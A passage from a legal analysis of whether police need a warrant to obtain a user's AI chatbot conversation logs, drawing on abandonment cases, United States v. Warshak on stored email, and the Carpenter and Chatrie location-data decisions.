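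Judges elsewhere need not follow *Hunt*. In April 2026, in *United States v. Austin Lodge*, the Fourth Circuit again judged abandonment by the objective circumstances that officers knew at the time, over a dissent by Judge Gregory. Lexipol, a company that publishes guidance for police, reports that Lodge lost and that he had tried to pass a backpack of drugs into a relative's home before discarding it. A backpack raises none of *Riley*'s concerns about data, but the ruling shows that flight still counts heavily in the Fourth Circuit.

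### How the test of intent applies to an account

In all these cases, judges infer intent from what the Ninth Circuit calls "words, acts or other objective indications." Fleeing and denying ownership usually count against the owner. The effect of time is less predictable. Welty cites a North Dakota ruling that a man had not abandoned a phone merely by failing to report it or try to retrieve it within a day. But in a case described in *Court Rules No Standing to Contest Search of Lost Cell Phone*, the Eleventh Circuit found that the owners of a phone left in a Walmart had abandoned it, despite evidence of repeated attempts to get it back. A lock was decisive in the Florida case but did not prevent a finding of abandonment against the burglar in South Carolina. The courts in *Samalia* and *Small* both mentioned that they saw no sign of a lock.

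Most of these signs concern an object that has left its owner's hands. A chat history is different because someone who throws a phone into a river can open the same chats on a laptop that evening. EPIC (2024), a privacy group that joined the ACLU's brief, made this point about cloud storage generally. In *Riley*, Roberts had already written that the comparison between a phone and a container "crumbles entirely" when the phone is used to reach data stored elsewhere. The Washington Supreme Court let an officer use the contacts on an abandoned phone, but it expressly left remote data and services for a later case, so it did not decide whether an officer could open a chatbot app and read a history stored on the provider's servers.

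A prosecutor could fairly argue that an account's password shows less about the user's wishes than a phone's passcode, because the provider required it. But the user may still rely on that password to keep others out.

### Users who leave, close or disown an account

Suppose the restaurant owner never deletes the chat about fire investigators but stops using the chatbot after the fire. Six months later, the detective asks the provider for the log. The prosecutor could compare the owner to Brown, who made no effort to recover his phone. But Brown's inaction suggested he had abandoned it because the phone was lost, whereas the owner has nothing to recover and can still log in at any time.

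A closer comparison is a case in Welty's survey in which a man moved out of his girlfriend's apartment and left an old, broken phone in a bedside table. She asked him to collect his things, and after several weeks she gave the phone to the police. The court held that he had abandoned the phone. A user who ignores repeated warnings that an inactive account is about to close might be in a similar position. Without such warnings, months of inactivity are weak evidence that the user has abandoned the account. The Alameda County District Attorney's Office advises that a motel guest who stays past checkout time has not automatically abandoned the room.

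Suppose the owner deliberately closes the whole account on the morning after the fire and can no longer log in. The prosecutor would cite *Fisher*, where the brothers lost access to their devices by selling the house, and fear of the police was no excuse. But the brothers knew the devices were still in the attic, while a user who closes an account usually expects the provider to erase the chats. In *Hunt*, the Ninth Circuit also contrasted the Fisher brothers with someone who had not willingly sold or given away a phone with its data intact. Under *Hunt*'s separate questions, closing the account ends the service but does not show that the user is willing to let others read the chats.

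Trying to destroy data does not always prevent a finding of abandonment, however. Welty describes a motel guest who smashed a phone's screen and left it under the bathroom sink. The trial judge found that he had abandoned it, and the Tenth Circuit let the finding stand while calling it debatable. That guest left the phone where the next guest or a cleaner could find it, whereas a closed account stays with the provider. A court that follows *Hunt* should therefore side with the user, but one that follows *Small* could treat the account as another item discarded in flight, particularly if the user closed it hours after the fire.

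An owner who tells the detective "I've never seen that account" has a much weaker privacy claim. Courts have repeatedly held that people who disown a phone give up their privacy in it. Welty cites a Missouri case in which a driver said that the phone plugged into his car was not his. An officer searched it without a warrant and found child pornography, and the court treated the denial as if the driver had thrown the phone out of the window. According to Justia's summary of *United States v. Ferebee* (2020), the Fourth Circuit ruled that a man abandoned a backpack by clearly disavowing it, even though he still had it. A court could likewise find that an owner who disowned an account had abandoned it while still logged in.

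The exact wording of a denial matters, though. The Alameda County District Attorney's Office distinguishes between denying any interest in a thing, which abandons it, and denying only ownership, which may not. In a Ninth Circuit case that Welty describes, a driver said his phones belonged to a friend, but he kept his expectation of privacy in them because he was using them with the friend's permission. Someone who says "that's my roommate's account, I just use it" could make the same argument. A North Carolina court discounted a man's denial that he owned a suitcase because it had his name on it and his companion said it was his. A court might likewise discount a person's denial that they own an account if it is registered to their email address and paid for with their card.

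Under *Small*, judges look at what officers knew when the search began, so a user's denial cannot justify a search of the log that came before it. A denial also affects only the constitutional claim, because the Stored Communications Act still governs what the provider may hand over. The Alameda office notes that a California statute also lets virtually all users of electronic devices challenge searches of records that a provider holds. However, someone who has just denied using the account would have trouble invoking it.

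## United States v. Warshak: email stored by a provider

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, held that police need a warrant to get a customer's email from the company that stores it. The case was decided years before anyone asked about chat logs, and it is the leading decision on whether police need a warrant for words that a customer has left on a company's server.

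Steven Warshak ran Berkeley Premium Nutraceuticals, a Cincinnati company that sold herbal supplements. Its best-known product was Enzyte, a supposed sexual aid. By 2004 the company had 1,500 employees and annual sales of around $250 million, much of it from fraud. An executive testified that Warshak had told him to fabricate the data for a customer study. The company also enrolled customers in repeat shipments without their consent and charged their credit cards. A jury convicted Warshak of fraud and money laundering.

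One of Warshak's email accounts was with NuVox Communications, an internet provider. NuVox normally deleted its copies of his messages once he had downloaded them to his own computer. In October 2004 the government asked NuVox to start keeping copies of every email he sent or received, and not to tell him. It then got the saved emails with a subpoena in January 2005, and more with a court order in May, neither of which required probable cause. In all, the government obtained about 27,000 emails without a warrant. Warshak found out in May 2006. The law had let the government delay telling him for 90 days at a time, but the government never renewed the first delay.

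Many of these copies existed only because the government had asked for them. Judge Damon Keith, who agreed with the result, called the practice "back-door wiretapping." Warshak had dropped his argument that the preservation request itself violated the Fourth Amendment, so the court ruled only on the later demands for the emails.

Even so, a user who deletes a chat can draw some support from the facts of Warshak. Warshak had set up his account so that NuVox's copies of his emails would be deleted, and the court still found that he had a right to privacy in the copies that remained. The support is limited because he had downloaded the emails to his own computer and nobody argued that he had abandoned them.

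### Letters, telephone calls and hotel rooms

The court applied the *Katz* test. It readily found that Warshak had expected privacy, because some of his emails were so damaging. In a few of them, he discussed whether his financial dealings might mislead federal investigators.

Judge Danny Boggs, writing for the majority, found this expectation reasonable by comparing email with sealed letters and telephone calls. Like Justice Brennan dissenting in *Greenwood*, he noted that police need a warrant for both, even though a postal worker could tear open the envelope and the telephone company could listen in. An email provider does the same job as the post office or the telephone company, so Boggs thought it would "defy common sense" to give email less protection.

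The government had noted earlier in the litigation that NuVox's subscriber agreement let the company access Warshak's emails for certain purposes. Boggs replied that a provider's ability or right to look at emails was not enough to end their privacy. At the time of *Katz*, telephone companies had the right to monitor calls when necessary to protect themselves against illegal use of their lines, and NuVox had reserved a similar right. He added that hotel guests keep their privacy even though maids come in to change the towels. But he allowed that a provider might defeat its users' privacy by announcing that it would audit, inspect and monitor their messages, so chatbot companies' terms matter.

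In *Greenwood*, Justice White treated the trash collector's opportunity to look inside a man's bags as a reason to reject his privacy claim. Boggs gave a provider's similar opportunity to read email very little weight. The decisions are compatible if the outcome depends on the service the customer wants, because an email provider, unlike a trash collector, keeps things for the customer.

Boggs gave two reasons why *Miller*, the bank records case, did not settle the matter. Miller's checks and deposit slips were simple business records, whereas emails can contain any kind of confidential communication. Miller had also given the bank information for it to use in its business, while NuVox was "an intermediary, not the intended recipient." Boggs did not say whether either reason would have been enough alone, which matters for chatbots because the second reason is much harder to apply to them.

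### Why the emails remained in evidence

Although Warshak won the constitutional argument, he could not keep the emails out of his trial. Under *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), courts generally admit evidence that officers obtained by relying in good faith on a statute, even if a court later finds the statute unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reasoned that suppression is meant to deter police misconduct, which it cannot do when the legislature made the mistake. The officers in Warshak's case had relied on the Stored Communications Act, which had been in force since 1986, and the Sixth Circuit knew of no successful Fourth Amendment challenge to it.

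The violation was probably harmless too. Prosecutors introduced only three of the NuVox emails, and these largely repeated the testimony of Warshak's accountant.

The court could have relied on the officers' good faith without deciding the privacy question. It decided the question anyway because, if every court avoided it, officers could go on relying on an unconstitutional statute indefinitely. It held that the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government obtain such emails without a warrant, and warned that officers could no longer reasonably assume otherwise.

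### The 180-day rule

The Act gives new email more protection than old email. The government needs a warrant for messages that an email provider has held in "electronic storage" for 180 days or less. For older messages, the Act's text also allows the government to use a subpoena or a court order if it notifies the user, though it can delay the notice. To get the order, the government must offer specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the messages are relevant to an investigation, a lower standard than probable cause.

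From the first day, the Act applies the lower standard to data held by a "remote computing service," a company that stores or processes data for customers. *The Next Generation Privacy Act* (Kerr, 2013) explains that hospitals and banks often bought such services in the 1980s, when computer storage was very expensive.

The preserved emails in *Warshak* were at most about four months old when the government subpoenaed them in January 2005, so their age was not the main issue. The government argued that an email is no longer in "electronic storage" once the user has opened it, which meant a message could lose the warrant requirement as soon as its owner read it. The Ninth Circuit had rejected that reading in 2004, and the Sixth Circuit did not decide which reading was correct.

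News reports usually explain the 180-day rule by saying that older emails were considered abandoned. Abdollah (2015) wrote in *House considers requiring search warrant to get old emails* that people in 1986 saw them this way because providers rarely had room to store emails for longer than six months. Shackford (2016), in *House Passes Bill Requiring Search Warrants to Access Your Old Emails*, also wrote that the law treats them as abandoned. If this is right, a prosecutor could argue that Congress has already applied something like the trash rule to words on a server.

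The explanation has some basis in how email worked at the time. A message typically waited on a central computer until the recipient downloaded it. A U.S. Senate committee report (1986) said that providers kept copies for about three months, so a message still there after six months might well have looked forgotten.

The Senate committee wrote that people's privacy interest in their data "should not change" when they leave it with a company, though it feared that courts might not protect that interest. The House Judiciary Committee expected courts to find that people who send and receive email have a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to a court opinion reprinted in HackerNoon's *Advancements in Technology Could Erode the Privacy Interests of American Citizens*.

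The Act's own rules also fit badly with the idea that old email is abandoned. Police can pick up abandoned property without a subpoena and without notifying its former owner. A hospital that sent its current records to an outside company for processing had plainly not abandoned them, yet the Act gave them the same lower protection as old email.

The 180-day rule looks more like a rule for bank records, which *Miller* addressed, than a rule for trash. According to the U.S. Senate report, the committee modeled this part of the bill on the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which Congress passed in 1978 to give bank customers some of the protection that *Miller* had denied them. That law also lets the government get records with a subpoena if it notifies the customer. High storage costs may explain why Congress thought six months was a long time to keep an email, but they don't show that Congress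 thought the user had thrown the email away.

Neither explanation helps the police much now. As Kerr points out, storage has become so cheap that providers routinely keep everything, so a message's age is little evidence of whether its owner still wants it. And the *Warshak* court rejected the comparison between email and bank records.

### Practice since 2010

*Warshak* binds federal courts in only four states, but it changed practice across the country. Federal prosecutors now generally get warrants for the contents of email, whatever its age. Pfefferkorn writes that refusing to hand over content without a warrant has been a standard policy for technology companies since the decision.

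Congress also came close to changing the statute. In April 2016 the House voted 419–0 for the Email Privacy Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*, the bill would have required a warrant for email regardless of how long a provider had stored it or whether the user had opened it. The Securities and Exchange Commission was a complication because it is a civil regulator that relies on subpoenas. The bill did not become law, so the 180-day rule remains in the statute. Prosecutors seldom use it for email, but those outside the Sixth Circuit could still try.

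A detective who used a subpoena to get the restaurant owner's chat would have trouble claiming good faith, even in a court that had never ruled on chatbots. Boggs wrote that officers who go beyond what a statute allows should not be able to say they relied on it. The chat was only days old, so if the Act protects it like new email, the subpoena violated the Act. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, the detective had no statute to rely on. The prosecutor's best hope would be to argue that the provider is a remote computing service, which the Act's text lets police subpoena, and that *Warshak* was only about email.

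### Is the provider the recipient of a prompt?

The first argument for treating prompts like email is that both contain a person's own words and can reveal illness, debts, plans or guilt. EFF treats a question to a chatbot like a drafted email or an online document. Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two surveillance law specialists whom Pfefferkorn quotes, argue that a prompt counts as the contents of a communication under the Act "even if there is no second party or communicant."

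The comparison with email is also weakest on this point, because a chat involves no other person. Warshak exchanged his emails with other people, and NuVox only carried them. A prompt goes only to the provider's own system, which must process the words to produce a reply. A prosecutor can therefore argue that the chatbot company is the intended recipient, which Boggs said NuVox was not. Someone who receives a letter may show it to the police, and the sender cannot object. On this view, the user is in the same position as Miller, whether or not they deleted the chat.

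The argument that software, unlike a bank teller, doesn't read anything in the ordinary sense probably adds little, because the Supreme Court treated automatic switches like human operators in *Smith*.

A more promising argument relies directly on the kind of information, which was Boggs's first reason for distinguishing *Miller*. A question about a symptom or a marriage has little in common with a deposit slip, whoever receives it. But Boggs gave two reasons, and a chatbot user may be able to rely on only the first. A court would then have to decide that the confidential nature of the words is enough by itself, which *Warshak* suggests but does not hold.

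The most persuasive argument that privacy doesn't depend on having a recipient besides the provider comes from things people store online without sending to anyone. If it did, a resignation letter left as an unsent email draft would have less protection than the same letter on its way to the boss, which would be strange. Boggs's holding covers emails "stored with, or sent or received through" a provider. An unsent draft is "stored with" the provider, although the court had no drafts before it. His comparison with hotels also supports this view, because a hotel gives guests a place to keep their belongings and doesn't deliver them to anyone.

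A prosecutor could reply that a company storing a draft only stores it, while a chatbot provider uses the words to generate an answer. That difference is real but smaller than it seems, because email and document services also process what people write, such as to check spelling or make it searchable. Few users would think that turning on a spelling checker means they are corresponding with the company. The remote computing services of 1986 are a less helpful example for users, because customers sent them data specifically for processing and Congress gave that data the weaker protection.

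The user can also argue that answering a prompt is different from keeping it. The provider resembles a recipient while the model is producing a reply. Afterward, the provider keeps the conversation in the account so that the user can come back to it, which is much closer to storing a document. Police who ask for a conversation log are asking for this stored copy. The argument is weaker if the provider also keeps the log for its own purposes, such as training a later model, because the log is then both the user's document and something the company uses in its business, as Miller's bank used his checks.

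## Chatrie v. United States: location records held by Google

*Warshak* does not fully settle the question for chatbots, because Judge Boggs relied partly on the fact that NuVox only carried emails to other people. Two Supreme Court decisions about location records help resolve it. Nobody sends these records to another person. The company that runs the service collects, stores and uses them in its own business, and the Court still held that police conduct a search when they obtain them.

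### Carpenter and seven days of phone records

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) arose from a string of robberies at Radio Shack stores. The police already suspected Timothy Carpenter, and they used court orders, which did not require probable cause, to get his phone's location records from his wireless carriers. A cell phone works by connecting to nearby antennas, and the carriers had logged the time and place of each connection. Prosecutors used the logs at trial to show that his phone had been near four of the robberies, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. The Sixth Circuit, which had decided *Warshak*, upheld his conviction because he had shared his location with the carriers.

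The Supreme Court reversed 5–4. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the government conducts a search when it obtains seven days of these records. One carrier had turned over 127 days of them, but the Court said seven were enough to decide the case. It left open whether police could get a shorter period without a warrant.

Roberts gave two reasons for not extending the third-party doctrine from the bank records in *Miller* and the dialed numbers in *Smith* to phone location records. The first was how much location records reveal. People carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, and the carrier's logs let the police trace anyone's past movements, even those of people nobody suspected at the time. The second was that users do not share these records in the ordinary sense of the word. People can hardly take part in modern life without a phone, and the phone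 creates the records without any act by the user beyond switching it on.

Roberts called the *Carpenter* decision narrow, and his point that phones share their location without any action by the user beyond turning them on seemed to exclude chatbots, which have nothing to record until somebody types. *Chatrie* considerably weakened that objection to applying *Carpenter* to chatbots.

### From nineteen phones to three

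At about 4:50 p.m. on May 20, 2019, a man handed a note demanding $100,000 to a teller at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. He then drew a gun, made the manager open a safe and left on foot with $195,000. Witness accounts and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a cell phone. The police could not find out anything else about him.

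In June the police got a warrant addressed to Google that named no suspect. It was a reverse warrant, which police use to learn from a company which users match a place, a search term or a prompt. With this type, a geofence warrant, they seek the users whose phones were inside a boundary on a map, in this case a circle with a radius of 150 meters around the credit union.

Google could answer because of an optional service called Location History, which more than 500 million people had turned on. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters, even when the owner was not using the phone. Google first gave the police data without names for 19 users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The officers chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle. The officers then chose three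 and learned their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area just after it.

Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude the data and everything it had led the police to, which could include a gun, a confession and nearly $100,000 in bands bearing the teller's signature. The judge ruled that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had reasonably relied on the warrant. Chatrie then entered a conditional guilty plea and received a 141-month sentence, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2025). On appeal, a Fourth Circuit panel held that there had been no search because he had voluntarily exposed two hours of location data to Google. The full Fourth Circuit split seven to seven on whether there had been a search and affirmed the trial court's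 decision in a one-sentence opinion.

On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but not with her reasons.

### Why two hours of data was enough

Kagan found that everything the Court had relied on in *Carpenter* applied at least as well to Google's records. They were far more precise than the carriers' logs and gave a phone's position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 for Carpenter's phone.

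The government mainly argued that two hours of data was too little for the Fourth Amendment to apply. It said a single stop at a doctor's office does not show why the person went. Kagan replied that even one trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defense lawyer can be private. She also rejected the argument that the Fourth Amendment applies only once an intrusion becomes large. The recordings in *Katz* lasted 18 minutes in all. And a two-hour limit does little to restrain officers who can pick whichever two hours interest them from a complete archive.

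At oral argument the government conceded that tracking someone into a home would probably be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Justice Kagan answered that whether something is a search cannot depend on what officers find, since they do not know that beforehand.

This part of the opinion helps chatbot users because a detective will often want only one conversation. After *Chatrie*, a prosecutor will have trouble defending a subpoena for a chat by arguing that the chat was short or turned out to contain nothing intimate.

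### The argument that users opted in

The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location, because a phone works without Location History, only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on, and turning it on took a deliberate act. A prosecutor could make the same argument about someone who uses a chatbot.

Kagan's first answer concerned how Google got people to agree. Google asked repeatedly and told Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without the service. It did not say in the prompt how often it would record their location, how precise the records would be or how it might give them to the government. Kagan found it hard to see how someone who agreed on those terms had, in any normal sense, shared a catalog of their movements.

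Prosecutors could get around that answer if a chatbot's provider had been more candid, but Kagan's other two answers would be harder to overcome. She thought a rule based on popularity would be unworkable. The government had said that the case would be "much closer" if 80 percent of active account holders had used Location History. She asked whether people would then lose their rights when a feature became less popular, or have them only if their age group used it heavily. Users and officers also could not know in advance where a court would draw the line.

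Her last answer was that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something. Sending a message on Gmail, uploading a picture to Google Photos and adding an entry to Google Calendar are all deliberate acts that put private material on a company's servers. The government's approach would fully protect only the data a phone gives off just by being switched on, although people carry phones to use what is on them. She concluded that users do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

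Kagan had already mentioned the same services when explaining why Location History was private. Users can edit it and consult it to recall where they ate or when they were last at a friend's home, so it serves as a personal journal. She wrote that this makes it similar to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably view as their own even when Google stores them. Users therefore reasonably expect the government not to look at them.

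That passage is probably the most helpful one in the opinion for someone whose chats the police want. The case was not about documents or emails, so a lower court could treat the comparison as an aside. But Kagan used it to support her conclusion about Location History, and that argument works only if people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their documents and emails. The passage also makes no exception for unsent documents, so it supports giving an unsent draft the same protection as an email.

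### What the Court left to the Fourth Circuit

A search can still be lawful if the police have a valid warrant, and the Court did not decide whether this one was valid. Chatrie compared the first step to a general warrant, the open-ended kind that the Fourth Amendment forbids, because it made Google search the records of hundreds of millions of people. He also objected that the later steps let officers choose whom to investigate further. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled for him at least on those later steps. The warrant said only that the police would "attempt" to narrow the list. They first asked for more data on all 19 users and settled for nine because Google insisted. The data on three of those nine showed trips to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

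The Court also declined to consider whether the good-faith exception allowed the evidence to stay in the case. The officers in *Warshak* had relied on a statute, but Chatrie's case involves the more common version of the exception, which covers reliance on a defective warrant and comes from *United States v. Leon* (1984). A defendant can overcome it by showing, for example, that the officers misled the magistrate, that the magistrate rubber-stamped the application, or that no reasonable officer would have trusted the warrant.

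Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought Chatrie's chances of doing this were virtually zero and called the Court's ruling an advisory opinion. Kagan replied that the Fourth Circuit was free to reconsider good faith, and that *Leon* had allowed courts to decide the constitutional question first to guide the police. Her argument was stronger. Chatrie's lawyers had warned in their *Reply Brief* (2025) that the government's position would keep geofence warrants from Supreme Court review "forever," because officers in every such case can claim they relied on a warrant.

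Still, Chatrie may gain nothing from his victory. Carpenter also won in the Supreme Court but then lost on good-faith grounds, as Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out. The day after *Chatrie*, the Court told the Eleventh Circuit and the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals to reconsider two other geofence cases, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026). In Chatrie's own case, a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad, Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports. That court had set the case for argument by October 20, 2026, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026).

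*Leon* would be little help to the detective who seeks the restaurant owner's chat with a subpoena, because a subpoena is not a warrant. If the detective got a warrant and a court later found it defective, the chat would very likely stay in evidence.

In July 2025, Google began storing Location History on users' devices instead of its own servers, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. A chatbot provider could likewise store conversation logs only on users' devices, but prompts would still pass through its servers if the model ran there.

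### Gorsuch's property theory

Gorsuch reached the same result by asking whether the location data belonged to Chatrie, rather than what privacy people expect. The Fourth Amendment protects a person's "effects," and he understood that word to have meant almost any kind of personal property when the Amendment was adopted.

He found that it did, because Chatrie had most of the rights that go with owning something. Google's agreement called the data "your" information. Chatrie could review, edit or export it, or delete it from Google's servers, whenever he liked. Google had also promised to guard it against unauthorized access, which gave him something like an owner's right to keep others out. Virginia's computer crime law describes computer data as property, and Gorsuch noted that many other states have similar laws.

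Google kept the data and could use it for certain purposes, but Gorsuch did not think this changed who owned it. People who give their car keys to a valet or leave a dog with a neighbor still own the car and the dog. Lawyers call this a bailment, in which an owner hands over property for a limited purpose but keeps ownership. A person can also object to a search without having complete ownership, as a tenant can when police search a rented house. On this view, the police searched Chatrie's effects when they compelled Google to go through his data for them, and again when they examined it themselves.

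This theory is attractive because it does away with the third-party doctrine. Gorsuch doubted that most Americans think they have no privacy in records held by their banks, pharmacists and doctors. He suspected the majority of giving the doctrine "a quiet burial" while pretending it was still in force.

Gorsuch's argument is weakest on whether the law treats such data as the user's property. In *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (Dorf on Law, 2026), Matthew Tokson observes that no authority directly says it does, and that courts have spent some sixty years developing the *Katz* test but have rarely had to decide who owns obscure kinds of data. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, on the TeachPrivacy blog (2026), is also skeptical of treating data as property, though he thinks the idea works better under the Fourth Amendment than in consumer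 privacy law. No other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion, and Kagan did not need his vote for a majority.

### Alito's dissent

Alito would have applied *Miller*, where the Court reasoned that a bank is a party to its customers' business and not "a neutral custodian" of their information. He thought the same was true of Google. In exchange for the service, Google could use Chatrie's location for its own purposes, such as sending him advertisements from nearby businesses. It also told users that it might share their information with law enforcement. Alito argued that by giving Google his location on those terms, Chatrie accepted the risk that the police would get it.

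Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of Alito's dissent about whether to take the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined much of the rest. She wrote separately that she did not object to *Carpenter* but did not think Chatrie could reasonably expect privacy in "data about his public movements" after voluntarily giving it to Google. A chatbot user also discloses a chat voluntarily, but nobody on the street can see it.

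Alito also denied that the police had taken any of Chatrie's property. Google had given them a spreadsheet of facts drawn from his Location History file, not the file itself, and in Alito's view nobody owns facts. If Chatrie had written a secret memoir of his crimes, Alito suggested, the police could still have asked its proofreader whether it placed him at the credit union. This answer to Gorsuch would not help the police much with chatbots, because a detective who asks for a conversation log wants the user's own words, the equivalent of the memoir itself.

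Alito's best argument concerned the limits of the majority's rule. People can hardly manage without payment cards, and card records can show visits to a psychiatrist or donations to a church as clearly as a phone's location can. Yet *Miller* still lets police get bank records without a warrant. In his view, a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments also fall squarely within the third-party doctrine, and a holding about cell-phone location does not officially change that. But he expected the limit to cell-phone location to disappear.

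Kagan did not really answer him in her opinion. She repeated *Carpenter*'s statement that location records are "qualitatively different" from bank records and telephone numbers, and *Just Security* is right that the Court has never fully explained why. Solove makes the related point that banks and telephones were also indispensable in the 1970s, so if people do not truly share information with services they cannot do without, it is hard to see why Miller and Smith lost.

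### Broad and narrow readings

Scholars disagree about how far *Chatrie* goes. Tokson reads it very broadly, describing the third-party doctrine as "on life support," and thinks the decision will protect a vast amount of internet activity, on phones and elsewhere. In *What is Fourth Amendment Law Going Forward?* (Dorf on Law, 2026), he proposes that courts now ask how revealing the information is, whether the technique could subject people to extensive surveillance, and whether the person disclosed the data so openly as to waive any right to it. Posting something publicly online might count as a waiver, but merely using an online service would not. All three factors would favor protecting a password-protected chat.

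Solove also thinks the decision leaves little of the doctrine. He finds three limits in the opinion, under which the doctrine might not cover data that amounts to an exhaustive chronicle of someone's life, data that people give up by using something indispensable, or data that they regard as their own. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Orin Kerr, who had supported the government in the case, called the result a surprise and said people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do at home.

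*Just Security*, by contrast, calls *Chatrie* a "modest and incremental" extension of *Carpenter* and finds Alito's alarm overblown. It notes that the Court did not address whether the government may buy such data from brokers. *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, from the law firm Stevens & Lee, says the Court left open whether and how the third-party doctrine applies to digital information. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* says the majority saw the case as a fairly straightforward application of *Carpenter*.

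The narrow reading describes the holding accurately. Kagan stated it in terms of Location History and the older carrier logs, and she distinguished *Miller* and *Smith* without overruling them. But the holding doesn't address chat logs, so a judge ruling on one will have to look at the reasoning, which fairly clearly favors the user. Tokson goes too far if he means that the third-party doctrine hardly matters anymore. Police can still use it to get bank records and dialed numbers, and perhaps a provider's billing records for a chatbot account.

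### Applying the majority's reasons to a conversation log

The Court's concern about how much records reveal clearly applies to conversation logs. The government argued in *Chatrie* that a stop at a doctor's office does not disclose the reason for the visit, but someone who asks a chatbot about a lump or a positive test has stated the reason. Old chats also let the police look back in time, since a provider may hold several years of them for someone who has just become a suspect.

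A prosecutor could answer that a chat log is less complete than a location record. Google recorded the location of Chatrie's phone every two minutes, whether or not he was thinking about it, while a chatbot records only what its user decides to type. Kagan's worry about a "virtual panopticon" depended on the ability to follow everyone everywhere, which chat logs do not provide. A judge who thinks constant tracking was central to the case could rely on this difference. But Kagan also said that whether something is a search does not depend on the quality or quantity of what the police obtain, and emails and calendars are no more complete than chats.

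Sharing is the harder issue. Kagan said that Chatrie had not shared his location "in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it." A chatbot user types each prompt on purpose and wants the provider's system to use it to produce a reply. A prosecutor can argue that this is sharing in exactly the sense Kagan described.

Typing a prompt deliberately should not be enough by itself to count as sharing it. People also type emails and calendar entries, which Kagan gave as examples of what the government's theory would wrongly expose. Wanting the company's system to use the information should not be enough either. Google used Location History to give people maps, recommendations and live commute updates. Kagan described these as content that Google created from the data, and a chatbot's reply is much the same kind of thing. The user wants the company to process the information for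 the user's benefit and does not want its employees to study it. If that did not count as sharing Chatrie's movements, it is hard to see why it should count as sharing the restaurant owner's question about fire investigators.

The comparison is imperfect because Location History ran in the background and most users had little idea how much it recorded, whereas people know what they type into a chatbot. A court could therefore accept everything Kagan wrote about Google's misleading prompts and still find that a chatbot user knew exactly what information the provider was getting. That finding would rely heavily on one part of her opinion, because she went on to reject the opt-in argument more generally, in a passage that did not depend on what Google had told users.

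Another problem is that Kagan's conclusion was about the ordinary things that cell-phone users do, and plenty of people use chatbots on a desktop computer. The owner might have used one in the restaurant's office to ask about fire investigators. A literal-minded judge could say that *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* protect phones because people carry them everywhere, which they don't do with desktop computers.

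A rule that required a warrant only for prompts typed on a phone would be odd in practice. The provider keeps one log for the account, so if a user started a conversation on a phone and finished it on a computer, the police would need a warrant for the first part but not the second. They usually could not know which part came from the phone before reading the log or other records, and Kagan objected to rules that leave officers unable to tell in advance whether they need a warrant. Her comparison with emails and documents also depended on whether the user views them as his own, and people don't view their writing differently because of the device they used.

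On the majority's reasoning, the police should need a warrant for a conversation log. That is a prediction about how courts will extend *Chatrie*, since none of its opinions mentions chatbots. A judge who thinks a prompt is more like a purchase than a document could still follow Alito's suggestion that such records remain under *Miller*, especially while the Supreme Court declines to say where the line is.

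### Who owns a conversation log

Gorsuch's test is in some ways easier for a chatbot user to pass than it was for Chatrie. Google's software compiled his location data from Wi-Fi networks, satellites and antennas, whereas a chatbot user writes the prompts. Users can typically reopen, export and delete their conversations, and a password keeps strangers out. The provider may have the right to review chats or train a model on them, but Google also had rights to use Chatrie's data, and Gorsuch compared those rights to the permission a car owner gives a valet. The replies are a little less clearly the user's because the provider's model wrote them, but a log of only one side of the conversation would usually still be revealing.

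In his *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr argued that Chatrie probably lacked the necessary control over his records and had chosen to turn Location History on. But he accepted that people have Fourth Amendment rights in "virtual private lockers" online, which gives some support for protecting saved chats. A saved chat fits the idea of a locker better than a location record does, because the user decides what goes into it. The opt-in argument would be a poor reason to deny protection to chats, since everyone who puts something in a locker chooses to do so.

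The terms of service matter more under a property theory than under the majority's approach. Gorsuch relied on the words of Google's agreement, so chatbot users would have a weaker case if the provider claimed ownership of their conversations or gave them no way to export or delete those conversations. Their claims would also depend partly on state property law, which a legislature can change, as the Iowa trash cases show.

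Deletion is the hardest case for this theory. Gorsuch counted the power to delete as evidence of ownership, so a user who deletes a chat is doing what an owner may do. But owners can also give up their property, and a prosecutor would say that the restaurant owner did so by deleting chats the morning after the fire. Deleting a chat is more like leaving a box at a storage company and later telling the company to burn it. A court that took bailment seriously should hold that, until the box is burned, the company holds it only on the owner's terms and may not show it to the police.

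## Commonwealth v. Kurtz and People v. Seymour: typed search queries

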